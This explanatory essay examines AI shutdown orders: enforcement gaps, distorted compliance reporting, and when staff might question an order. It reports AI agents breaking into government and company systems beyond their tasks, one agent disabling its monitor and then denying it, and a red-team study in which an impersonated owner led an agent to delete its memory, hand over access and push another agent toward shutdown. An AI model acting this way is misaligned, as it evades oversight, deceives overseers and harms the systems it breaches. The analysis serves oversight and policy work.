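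The manufacturer, Super Micro Computer, sent its compliance staff in August 2025, and they recorded 2,107 servers. That December a camera filmed a broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers the day before a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Another defendant, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third is at large. Super Micro is not a defendant.

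Inspectors could have caught the dummies by choosing a few servers at random and running a calculation on them. The test requires someone who can set up an AI server, as well as power and cooling that a warehouse may not have. Inspectors who can't run it have to rely on labels and on whoever the company sends to meet them.

Quick action by enforcers did not settle the case of the Singaporean company Megaspeed. BIS agents visited the company with local police in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

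EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at more than 136,000 chips. In November 2026, seventeen months after the agents' visit, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of the chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)). The company says it takes export law seriously, but it is paying for the count while under investigation.

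BIS will soon have more to check. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that it would require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also brings much closer scrutiny of sales to data centres that outside companies run abroad, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

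### What a global halt would ask of enforcers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, have proposed far more inspection than this. In their July 2025 paper, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres periodically and monitoring them continuously as "high", meaning that these measures face no technological hurdle. The rating doesn't cover staffing, however, and the 23 checks that BIS never made required no new technology.

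In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than some well-known models of 2025 required, and monitor those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

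Police and intelligence agencies would have to find the world's existing AI chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits that one country can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two ordinary servers.

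The low limit makes it harder to hide a dangerous project, but it also greatly increases the number of places police might have to search. If differences between chip models are ignored, someone could split a stock the size of Megaspeed's into 8,500 lots of 16, each legal on its own. Police would then have to find out whether the same person controlled them all, which would be more like the work of California's gun agents than a raid on a bunker.

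Inspectors would also have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites, at least at first. If that meant keeping one inspector on duty at each site at all hours, a hundred sites would need more than 400 inspectors. BIS's whole enforcement unit has 299 positions. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls built into the chips will eventually reduce the number of inspections, but Barnett and colleagues rate the readiness of such controls as "low".

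## What those who gave the order are told

Officials who can't keep an inspector at every site have to rely on reports, often written by the people who would be blamed for a failed shutdown. Reporting distortion is the gap between what frontline staff did and what those who gave the order are told, and it can be large even when nobody lies.

### What "done" can mean

Several people can truthfully report that they have done their part while the AI system keeps running.

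| Who reports "done" | What they may mean | What could still be running |
|---|---|---|
| Company lawyer | We accepted the order and passed it on | Everything |
| Operations manager | I issued the work ticket | Everything, if nobody has picked the ticket up |
| Data centre technician | I pulled the cables on my list | Machines with a second connection, or missing from the list |
| Developer's engineer | The jobs on my screen have ended | Jobs the screen doesn't show, and copies elsewhere |
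| Company spokesperson | Customers can no longer use the model | The model inside the company |

The official wants to know whether the system can still act anywhere. No one listed in the table can answer that alone, and each may think the official was asking only about their own part.

### How bad news gets lost on the way up

Managers shorten reports because their superiors have no time to read everything. A manager who receives "38 sites confirmed, 2 waiting for a contractor" might pass on "nearly complete", which an aide could turn into "on track" in a minister's briefing. The briefing would then leave out the two unfinished sites, which were the only ones that needed the minister's attention.

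The American economists Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), treated it as normal for reports to lose content on the way up a large organisation, much as orders do on the way down. Downs gave the example of an organisation with seven levels. If each official passes on half of what arrives from below, only 1/64 of the original information, or less than 2%, reaches the top.

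Some of this loss is useful, since nobody could run a department while reading every technician's notes. But Downs also argued that officials tend to exaggerate the facts that make them look good and play down the rest. Suppose technicians report equal amounts of good and bad news, and three managers in turn each pass on 80% of the good news they receive but only 40% of the bad. About 51% of the good news and 6% of the bad reaches the official who gave the order, or eight pieces of good news for every piece of bad.

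Downs thought experienced superiors correct for subordinates' exaggeration by discounting what they hear. To do that well, they have to know how much each subordinate exaggerates. An official who orders an AI shutdown may never have dealt with the company. If the official discounts every report equally, honest managers gain nothing from being honest.

Workers may hide a failure because they fear blame. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) uses a mathematical model to show that they may also shade their reports when they have nothing to hide. In the model, a firm pays a worker to find something out but can't check the answer directly. The supervisor therefore looks into the same question, and the firm rewards the worker when their findings agree. A worker who has some idea of what the supervisor thinks will then move the report towards that view.

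A larger reward makes the worker try harder to find the truth but also makes agreeing with the supervisor more valuable. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to avoid incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. In the model, firms also make more decisions centrally than they would if workers had no reason to conform.

An official who phones a technician and asks "It's off now, isn't it?" shows which answer they want. If the technician has checked only half the racks, the easiest reply is yes. This account applies best to systems that only insiders can see. It fits Fable 5 less well, because any customer could check that it had been withdrawn.

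Advisers can slant their advice even when they and their superiors want nearly the same thing. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with a decision-maker about which of several projects is best, but sees no value in rejecting them all, which the decision-maker can do. If rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the decision-maker, the adviser recommends projects that look better, even when both would prefer the result of a different one.

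For example, an engineer might believe that revoking an agent's credentials would contain it best, but fear that an official who isn't convinced will order the whole building switched off. Pulling the network cables is easier to explain, so the engineer recommends that, and the official never learns about the option the engineer thought was better.

### Forty reports of success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government orders forty sites to stop running a model. Each site has a 90% chance of complying, and a site that complies always reports "done". A site that doesn't comply still reports "done" 80% of the time, through dishonesty or error.

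Every one of the forty sites reports "done". The chance that a given site has really stopped is

c / (c + (1 − c)r)

where c is the chance of complying and r is the chance that a site that hasn't complied reports "done" anyway. With c = 0.9 and r = 0.8, this is about 92%. That sounds reassuring, but the chance that all forty have stopped is 0.918^40, or about 3%. On average, between three and four sites are still running.

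Before any reports came in, the chance that all forty sites would stop was about 1.5%. Forty favourable reports only double that chance, to about 3%. All forty sites will report "done" about 45% of the time, and an official who takes this as proof that they all stopped will usually be wrong.

An independent meter at each site would raise the chance that all forty have stopped. If each meter catches 95% of false reports and never raises a false alarm, that chance is about 84% when every site reports "done" and no meter detects a false report.

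| Non-complying sites that report "done" | Chance that all forty have stopped | With the meters |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 84% |
| 50% | 12% | 89% |
| 20% | 42% | 96% |

The meters help more than a large improvement in honesty would. Even if only one in five non-complying sites misreported, at least one of the official's sites would more likely than not still be running.

These figures hold only if the sites, their reports and the meters' errors are independent of one another. If one contractor manages all forty sites, they may all stop or all fail to stop. In the extreme case, where they also send identical reports, the official learns no more from forty reports than from one, and the chance that all have stopped is about 92%. A shared fault can also make the meters useless. If they measure only electricity from the grid, they will miss every site that has switched to its own generators,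 and the chance that all have stopped would be back to 3%.

### When officials have numbers to hit

Chinese government statistics on accidental deaths show signs of distorted reporting. In 2004 China began giving each province "death ceilings", limits on the number of people who could die in various kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling harmed officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) found a sharp break in reported deaths at the ceiling for every category of accident, which is hard to explain unless some officials adjusted the count.

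The programme may still have saved lives. Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives. But this finding also relies on reported deaths, so some of the decline could have come from the same manipulation.

Air pollution data had a similar problem. Chinese cities earned credit for "blue-sky days", when the official pollution index was 100 or lower. Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang examined the cities' own daily reports from 2001 to 2010 in a 2014 paper, *"Effortless Perfection"*. They found a suspicious break in the reported values at the cut-off in about half of the cities, and suspicious reports were more common on days when they would be hardest to detect.

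Michael Greenstone and colleagues later studied China's switch from pollution reports that local officials could alter to automatic monitoring. Reported concentrations of PM10, a kind of fine dust, immediately rose by about 35%. The rise presumably reflected earlier underreporting rather than a sudden increase in pollution in each city on the day its monitors were automated.

A manager who faces a fine for missing a shutdown deadline has a similar motive to report success. But researchers could detect the Chinese manipulation only because they had many reports to compare. A single report that a system was shut down at 11:58 p.m., just before a midnight deadline, doesn't prove that the manager lied, and shutdown orders are too rare for anyone to look for a pattern.

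### The power cuts that PJM didn't get

Reports can also be badly wrong because people disagree about what they are measuring. PJM, the grid operator whose data centres dropped off the network in July 2026, pays some large electricity users to reduce their demand when it asks. Companies called curtailment service providers recruit these customers and tell PJM how large a reduction to expect. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, PJM needed those reductions quickly.

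PJM's review of the storm, published in July 2023, compared the providers' estimates with what its operators could see on the grid. The figures below are approximate.

| | Reduction that providers reported PJM could expect | Reduction that PJM observed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 4,300 MW | 1,100 MW | About a quarter |
| 24 December | 7,400 MW | 2,400 MW | About a third |

Much of the gap came from the baseline. Under a common type of contract, a customer promises to bring its consumption below a fixed level, and PJM measures the reduction from the customer's usual peak. A factory that had already closed for Christmas could meet its obligation without switching anything off. The provider could truthfully report that the customer had complied, but PJM's operators got no reduction in demand.

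An AI company ordered to cut a model's computing by 90% could similarly measure the cut from the model's busiest day. If computing had already fallen by half since then, the company could report a 90% cut after removing only 80% of what was running when the order arrived.

PJM's operators could at least check independently, by watching total demand. They knew that evening that they weren't getting the response they had expected, though they couldn't tell which customers were responsible. A government has no equivalent measure of how much work an AI agent is doing.

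### Three months before Canberra knew

Some reports are accurate but arrive too late to be useful. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a research task about medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

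| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency confirms that the website was vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

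The three months were made up of three delays. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out only through a review of billions of past test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face breach in July. It then took 29 days to tell Australia. The last nine days of delay were within the Australian government.

OpenAI said it waited to share its findings with the Australian government because it needed time to investigate and wanted to give a full account (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both its agents' intrusions into government websites and its own response.

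The choice of address made things worse. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to the agency's inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody noticed it until a daily check almost 36 hours later. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that an OpenAI model had used it to read files on the server, but staff who check such an inbox presumably see many messages about vulnerabilities. They spent several days confirming that the flaw was real before the news reached senior officials.

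A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. The 15-day reporting rule in the AI Kill Switch Act would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. But the 15 days would not have started until the company knew of the breach, and the bill's exclusion for structured testing might have meant that no report was due.

OpenAI also decided which incidents to disclose. Its agents accessed four Australian sites in ways that raised questions. The company judged that one incident, involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age describes the same incident as an unsuccessful attempt to reach non-public medical data. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a government that hears only about successful intrusions will underestimate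 how often agents attempt them.

The breach did not involve a shutdown order, and nobody in Canberra could have given one in time because they hadn't heard of the agent. But a report of a failed shutdown might well take the same route, starting with a security team that wants to be certain before it reports and ending in an inbox that someone checks once a day.

### An agent that denied removing its monitor

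In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent doing routine programming work had removed a monitoring tool and then told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agent might simply have been too persistent in pursuing its task, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

People also falsely report compliance, as some of Milgram's volunteers did when they told the experimenter by telephone that they were raising the voltage. Those volunteers knew their reports were false. It is unclear whether the agent had anything like an intention to deceive, because language models sometimes describe their own work wrongly for no apparent reason.

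An official who relies on a false report would be misled whatever the agent's motive, although the motive matters for preventing a repeat. If an engineer asks the agent whether it has stopped and passes on its false answer, the engineer misreports in good faith, and so does the manager who summarises the engineer's report. By the time the report reaches the official, several honest people may have endorsed it without checking the machine.

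### When the company doesn't know

A company can promptly report everything it knows and still be wrong. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of what its models did for cases like this.

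Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

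Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, but the wider search would still overlook any kind of incident that both the scan and Claude tend to miss.

Anthropic discovered the fourth incident because it had to prepare its records for an outside organization, METR. Assembling the transcripts led its staff to check something they had taken for granted. METR had not found the incident, and perhaps never would have.

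Anthropic also discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, and Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of those risks after finding it. During those months, anyone who asked the company whether the safeguards were working would probably have been told, sincerely but wrongly, that they were.

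OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach was also mistaken. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In July the company described a single system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of a test. Later investigations, which Perez summarises, found that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another and 700 of them had joined the attack. An official who ordered a stop based on the July account might have been satisfied when engineers halted one agent.

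OpenAI reported quickly on Hugging Face but got important facts wrong, and it took so long over Medicare that it told the government too late. Officials who need to act within hours will have to accept early reports that are partly wrong. Companies will be reluctant to send such reports if every correction makes the earlier version look like a lie.

### What outside reviewers can see

An independent reviewer could correct a company's account, but only as far as the reviewer's access allows. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

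Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. So the company's conclusion could be correct even if its evidence was not strong enough to establish it.

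Jurkovic and colleagues read a fuller internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring that was supposed to warn of trouble.

The review relied entirely on that internal report, so it could not reveal problems that Anthropic had not noticed or written down. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing and let the review be published with its criticism of the company. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion. Still, the public may never hear about reviews that a company with a veto blocks.

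METR later got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, since the details that would let an outsider check METR's reasoning would also help a competitor.

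METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. If a shutdown order depended on such a threshold, the official responsible could receive honest reports from two people who had seen much the same evidence but disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed.

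## When hesitation or disobedience is the safer course

Honest experts can disagree from the same evidence about whether an AI system is dangerous, so officials will sometimes order a shutdown by mistake. A technician who hesitates may then prevent harm, but hesitation may allow far more harm when the order is justified.

### The case for questioning an order

The argument for frontline discretion starts from the premise that some orders will be bad. An order may come from an impostor, or from an official who has misread the evidence or has no legal power to give it.

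Impostors can already give convincing orders. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the firm's finance chief and other colleagues. Criminals who can do that could also impersonate an official ordering a shutdown.

Mistaken shutdown orders are also likely. The June order against Anthropic may have been one, since an outside expert who read the evidence saw little danger. An official who answers to a frightened public may order a shutdown on weak evidence. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll, taken after the "rogue" AI incidents of that summer, in which six in ten US adults thought the possibility that AI will someday destroy humanity was at least a moderate risk.

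The law gives officials little guidance about when to use the power to shut down AI. Klaassen and Frazier warn that it is unclear who would trigger an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, describes a government with enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Under rules this vague, an official could exceed their legal authority in good faith.

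The second premise is that frontline staff sometimes know things the official does not. An official who has traced an attack to a data centre may not know that the same racks hold a hospital's patient records, though a technician on site might. But the official may have intelligence that nobody in the building is allowed to see, so a technician who notices nothing wrong has learned very little about whether the order is justified.

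The third premise is that a wrongful stop can do serious harm. If it couldn't, staff could obey every order and dispute it later.

### What a wrongful stop can do

McEachran (2026) argues in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a sudden shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for one. How badly it would hurt them depends on what they can fall back on. Doctors who use a model to write up consultations can type their own notes for a day. A utility that uses one to forecast electricity demand may have trouble if the engineers who used to do this have left.

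A software failure in 2024 gives some idea of the disruption a sudden AI shutdown could cause. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but many organisations took days to recover because staff had to repair machines by hand. Withdrawing an AI model wouldn't crash its customers' computers, so most of them should recover faster. But many hospitals and airlines evidently depended on one supplier and had no good substitute ready.

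*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, dismisses the scenarios behind the AI Kill Switch Act as science fiction. The headline's prediction is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when Fable 5 was offline for 18 days with no reported disaster. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few essential services could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's other models kept running.

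The June order took a tool away from people who defend computer networks. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. Security experts worry that defenders have only a short time to do this before attackers make full use of similar AI. The order also threatened to shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models, and US officials refused a British request for an exemption.

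Shutting down an AI system that monitors a network could leave the network unwatched, so a forged shutdown order would be a useful first step for someone planning a break-in.

Officials could also use a shutdown to punish a company they dislike. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the AI blogger thezvi wrote in June that the White House had withdrawn Fable 5 "largely for ideological pettiness". Taylor Budowich, a former deputy White House chief of staff, denied that the dispute was personal or political. An engineer ordered to shut down a model can't determine who is right, and knowing might not help her decide whether to comply, because an official who dislikes a company can still be right that its model is dangerous.

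### The case for obeying first

Despite this view of the June order, thezvi thinks the government must be able to demand that a model go offline, and that Anthropic should have complied when officials called. In thezvi's view, a company should take the model down first and argue afterwards, "no matter how deeply stupid the request was", because a later request may be a good one. The only exception is an obvious "hit job", in which officials knew that the danger wasn't real and the company might never get its model back.

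That exception is narrow, but it still requires a company to judge officials' motives while its own revenue is at stake. Individual staff can have a similar conflict of interest. An engineer who says an order looks mistaken may have spotted an error, or she may be reluctant to switch off a system she spent two years building, and she may not know herself which it is.

Delay can also cause permanent harm. If an agent copies itself while its operators argue about stopping it, nobody can recall those copies, whereas a company can restart a system it stopped by mistake. This favours stopping first, but not in every case, because a patient could die during a mistaken shutdown.

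Finally, if technicians ignore orders that seem doubtful, an agent or its owner can avoid a shutdown just by creating doubt. A message that appears to come from head office and describes the order as a training exercise might be enough.

An invented example shows how accurately engineers would have to judge orders for disobedience to reduce harm overall. Suppose that 95 of every 100 orders are justified and five are bad. Obeying a bad order does 100 units of harm, and ignoring a justified one does 1,000. Engineers who judge each order for themselves catch three of the five bad ones, which prevents 300 units of harm. Wrongly refusing an average of 0.3 of the 95 justified orders, or about one in 300, would cancel that benefit.

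Few people could judge that well from a work ticket and a screen of logs. The standard is lower when a wrongful stop is more dangerous. If a wrongful stop did as much harm as ignoring a justified order, the engineers could refuse about one justified order in 32 before their judgement did more harm than good. Both figures leave out the time the engineers spend deciding, which also delays justified orders.

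### Stanislav Petrov's 50-50 guess

Defenders of discretion often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who told his story in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Petrov was on duty at an early-warning base near Moscow early on 26 September 1983 when its computers indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. His instructions were to report any launch to the military leadership.

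The system gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov found it suspiciously clear, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he doubted this was possible in the circumstances. Radar operators also told him they had registered no missiles, but the rules required him to rely on the computer. He called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had hit the Soviet Union, and he knew he had been right.

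Petrov's story supports two premises of the case for discretion. He knew about the conflicting radar evidence, which his superiors might not have had time to consider, and acting on the false alarm could have killed millions of people. It is less certain that he prevented a war, because he didn't control any missiles and the leaders who did might also have doubted the alert.

Petrov's success is weak evidence for letting every duty officer decide. He later put the odds that the alert was real at about 50-50. Had he guessed wrong, his country would have lost much of its warning time. He also thought his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm, so the result depended on who was working that night. And an officer who wrongly dismissed a real attack would probably not have survived to describe the decision.

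When Petrov hesitated over a missile warning, he delayed a process that might have ended in an irreversible nuclear attack. Most AI shutdowns can be reversed, so his example is a better reason to hesitate before erasing the only copy of a model's weights than before pausing the model for an hour.

### The seawater that kept flowing at Fukushima

On 12 March 2011, the day after an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, its manager, Masao Yoshida, was running short of fresh water for the Unit 1 reactor and decided to use seawater. At about 6:05 p.m. the plant learned that the industry minister had also ordered this, and pumping began at 7:04, according to *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*, by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

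Twenty-one minutes later, TEPCO's liaison at the Prime Minister's office said the office had not yet approved the use of seawater. Headquarters and the plant discussed this and agreed to suspend pumping. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) explains that Prime Minister Naoto Kan had asked whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction. The liaison felt that TEPCO should convince Kan before continuing, and expected the pause to be short. The instruction to stop came from TEPCO's own managers, who were guessing what the Prime Minister would accept.

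Yoshida believed that cooling the reactor mattered more than anything else. By his own later account, he quietly told the man in charge of pumping to continue, then loudly ordered a halt so that headquarters would hear it over the video link. TEPCO believed for more than two months that pumping had stopped for nearly an hour, and said so publicly before Yoshida told the truth in late May.

The inquiries mostly criticised Yoshida's superiors. TEPCO concluded that headquarters had confused the plant's work by putting an outsider's opinion ahead of the judgement of the manager responsible for the emergency, and it recommended a review of the chain of command. TEPCO had an obvious interest in blaming the Prime Minister's office, but other investigators also thought the office should have left the decision about seawater to TEPCO. Scientific American's *Chaos among Officials Bedeviled Japan During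 2011 Tsunami Disaster* describes an inquiry report that records both Yoshida's disobedience and his superiors' confusion.

Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) notes that direct exposure to radiation killed nobody. It credits Yoshida, others who risked their lives at the plant, the people who supported them, "and perhaps luck".

These findings support Yoshida's decision to keep pumping much more than his decision to hide it. As plant manager, he had authority over emergency measures under TEPCO's rules, and a minister had ordered the seawater injection. He could have told headquarters that he was going to continue. He might reasonably have feared that his superiors would insist he stop or replace him, and that the argument would take too long. But his deception led them to believe the injection had stopped. If Kan's fear of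 a chain reaction had proved correct, the people responsible for the response would not have known that seawater was still going into the reactor.

It is also unclear how much the pumping achieved that evening. Much of the fuel in Unit 1 had already melted, and TEPCO later concluded that some of the water from the fire engines had probably leaked into other pipes instead of reaching the reactor.

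Even if the seawater had saved the reactor, that would not justify lying to headquarters, because a manager with poor judgement could hide a refusal just as easily. An engineer who secretly keeps an AI model running may be certain that the model is protecting a hospital, but an official who receives a false report that it has stopped can't distinguish that engineer from one who lies to keep a bonus.

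Yoshida's case is comparable to only some shutdown orders, because headquarters told him to stop a safety measure. It is closer to an order to switch off an AI system that is defending against a cyberattack than to an order to switch off one that is carrying out the attack.

### An AI agent that trusted a display name

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the recipient of an order, unlike Yoshida, doesn't know who is giving it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, used the chat service Discord and could run commands on their own virtual computers.

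A researcher asked an agent called Ash for private information about other users, and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID number had not changed, and refused again.

The researcher then opened a new private channel, still under the name "Chris". Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, instructions and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. According to the case summary, Ash also "complied with system shutdown", but the published screenshot shows it only starting to prepare a shutdown.

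Ash had a working method for detecting an impostor but didn't use it in the new channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into an agent's instructions, though they note this is harder when an agent works across several services. Human staff can make a similar mistake. If a guard turns away a suspicious caller and tells nobody, the caller can try again with the next shift.

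In a separate test, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a rulebook that the researcher could edit, then added an invented holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day". On that day, Ash emailed another agent to try to manipulate it into shutting down. An AI system can therefore send false shutdown orders as well as obey them.

The researchers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often agents fall for such tricks. Newer models may also do better. People can telephone the supposed sender on a number they already have, an advantage Ash did not use.

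### Is it genuine, is it lawful, is it wise?

Ash needed to find out who had sent the order, while Petrov and Yoshida had to judge whether following their instructions would do more harm than good. These tasks require different knowledge and take different amounts of time, though people often describe both as questioning an order. A company's lawyer may also have to decide whether the official had the power to give the order.

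| Check | What it asks | Who can answer | Usual time | Place at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Did the named official really send this? | Anyone who can contact the official independently | Minutes | Always |
| Lawful | Does the official have the power to order this? | A lawyer | Minutes to days | Only for an obviously illegal order |
| Wise | Will stopping do more good than harm? | The official, with facts from staff | Hours or longer | Only for immediate danger to life |

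Staff who carry out a shutdown should first check that the order is genuine. The check is quick, requires no understanding of the AI system, and rarely blocks a real order. It also gives staff little room to act on private motives, because once the official who issued the order confirms it, there is nothing left to check. An AI agent might copy itself during a five-minute phone call, but an agent that fast would probably have escaped before the order arrived.

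An order's lawfulness should mostly be checked before the order reaches a technician. A technician on a night shift can't decide whether a statute covers AI, and should be able to assume that the company's lawyer has reviewed the order. Similarly, American military law requires soldiers to presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. Private staff aren't bound to obey as soldiers are, but the same rule would let a technician refuse to destroy evidence without having to give an opinion on export law.

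The lawyer's check will sometimes stop a shutdown that most people would want. Colgan and colleagues describe legal obstacles that would give a utility's lawyer good grounds to object to an order to cut an AI system's power.

Even an accurate reading of an order may not reveal what the official wants. The June letter to Anthropic required only that foreigners lose access. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted more, people familiar with a call that evening told the Wall Street Journal, as thezvi recounts. Lutnick reportedly replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive said the order meant the company couldn't have the model out.

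Officials should weigh most of the arguments for and against a shutdown order before they send it. Perez, who favours a public emergency power to stop AI systems, quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe models only through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In such a process, officials could hear from the company's engineers and compare the danger of the system with the harm of stopping it. Without that process, the arguments are likely to start when the order reaches the company, as they did in June.

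A worker about to disconnect a rack may see an immediate danger to life that the official who ordered the shutdown doesn't know about, such as a patient monitor that depends on that rack. She should tell the official and wait briefly for an answer. Grid operators already work under a similar rule when an instruction would be unsafe to follow.

If the official confirms the order and she still believes it will kill someone, she can refuse. But she should tell the official at once that she is refusing, so that the official can warn the hospital, change the order or send somebody else.

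## Designing orders that will be carried out

Officials can prevent many refusals and mistakes by wording an order more precisely, rehearsing it with the data centre and settling in advance who pays if the order turns out to be wrong. Hardly anyone has tried these measures with AI systems, so the evidence comes mostly from power grids, hospitals, refineries and aviation.

### An order that needs little interpretation

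An order should name the system, the action, the deadline and the state in which to leave the machines, rather than rely on an ambiguous word like "isolate". For example, an order could read, "By 10 p.m., unplug every network cable from racks 14 to 19. Leave the power on and do not log in."

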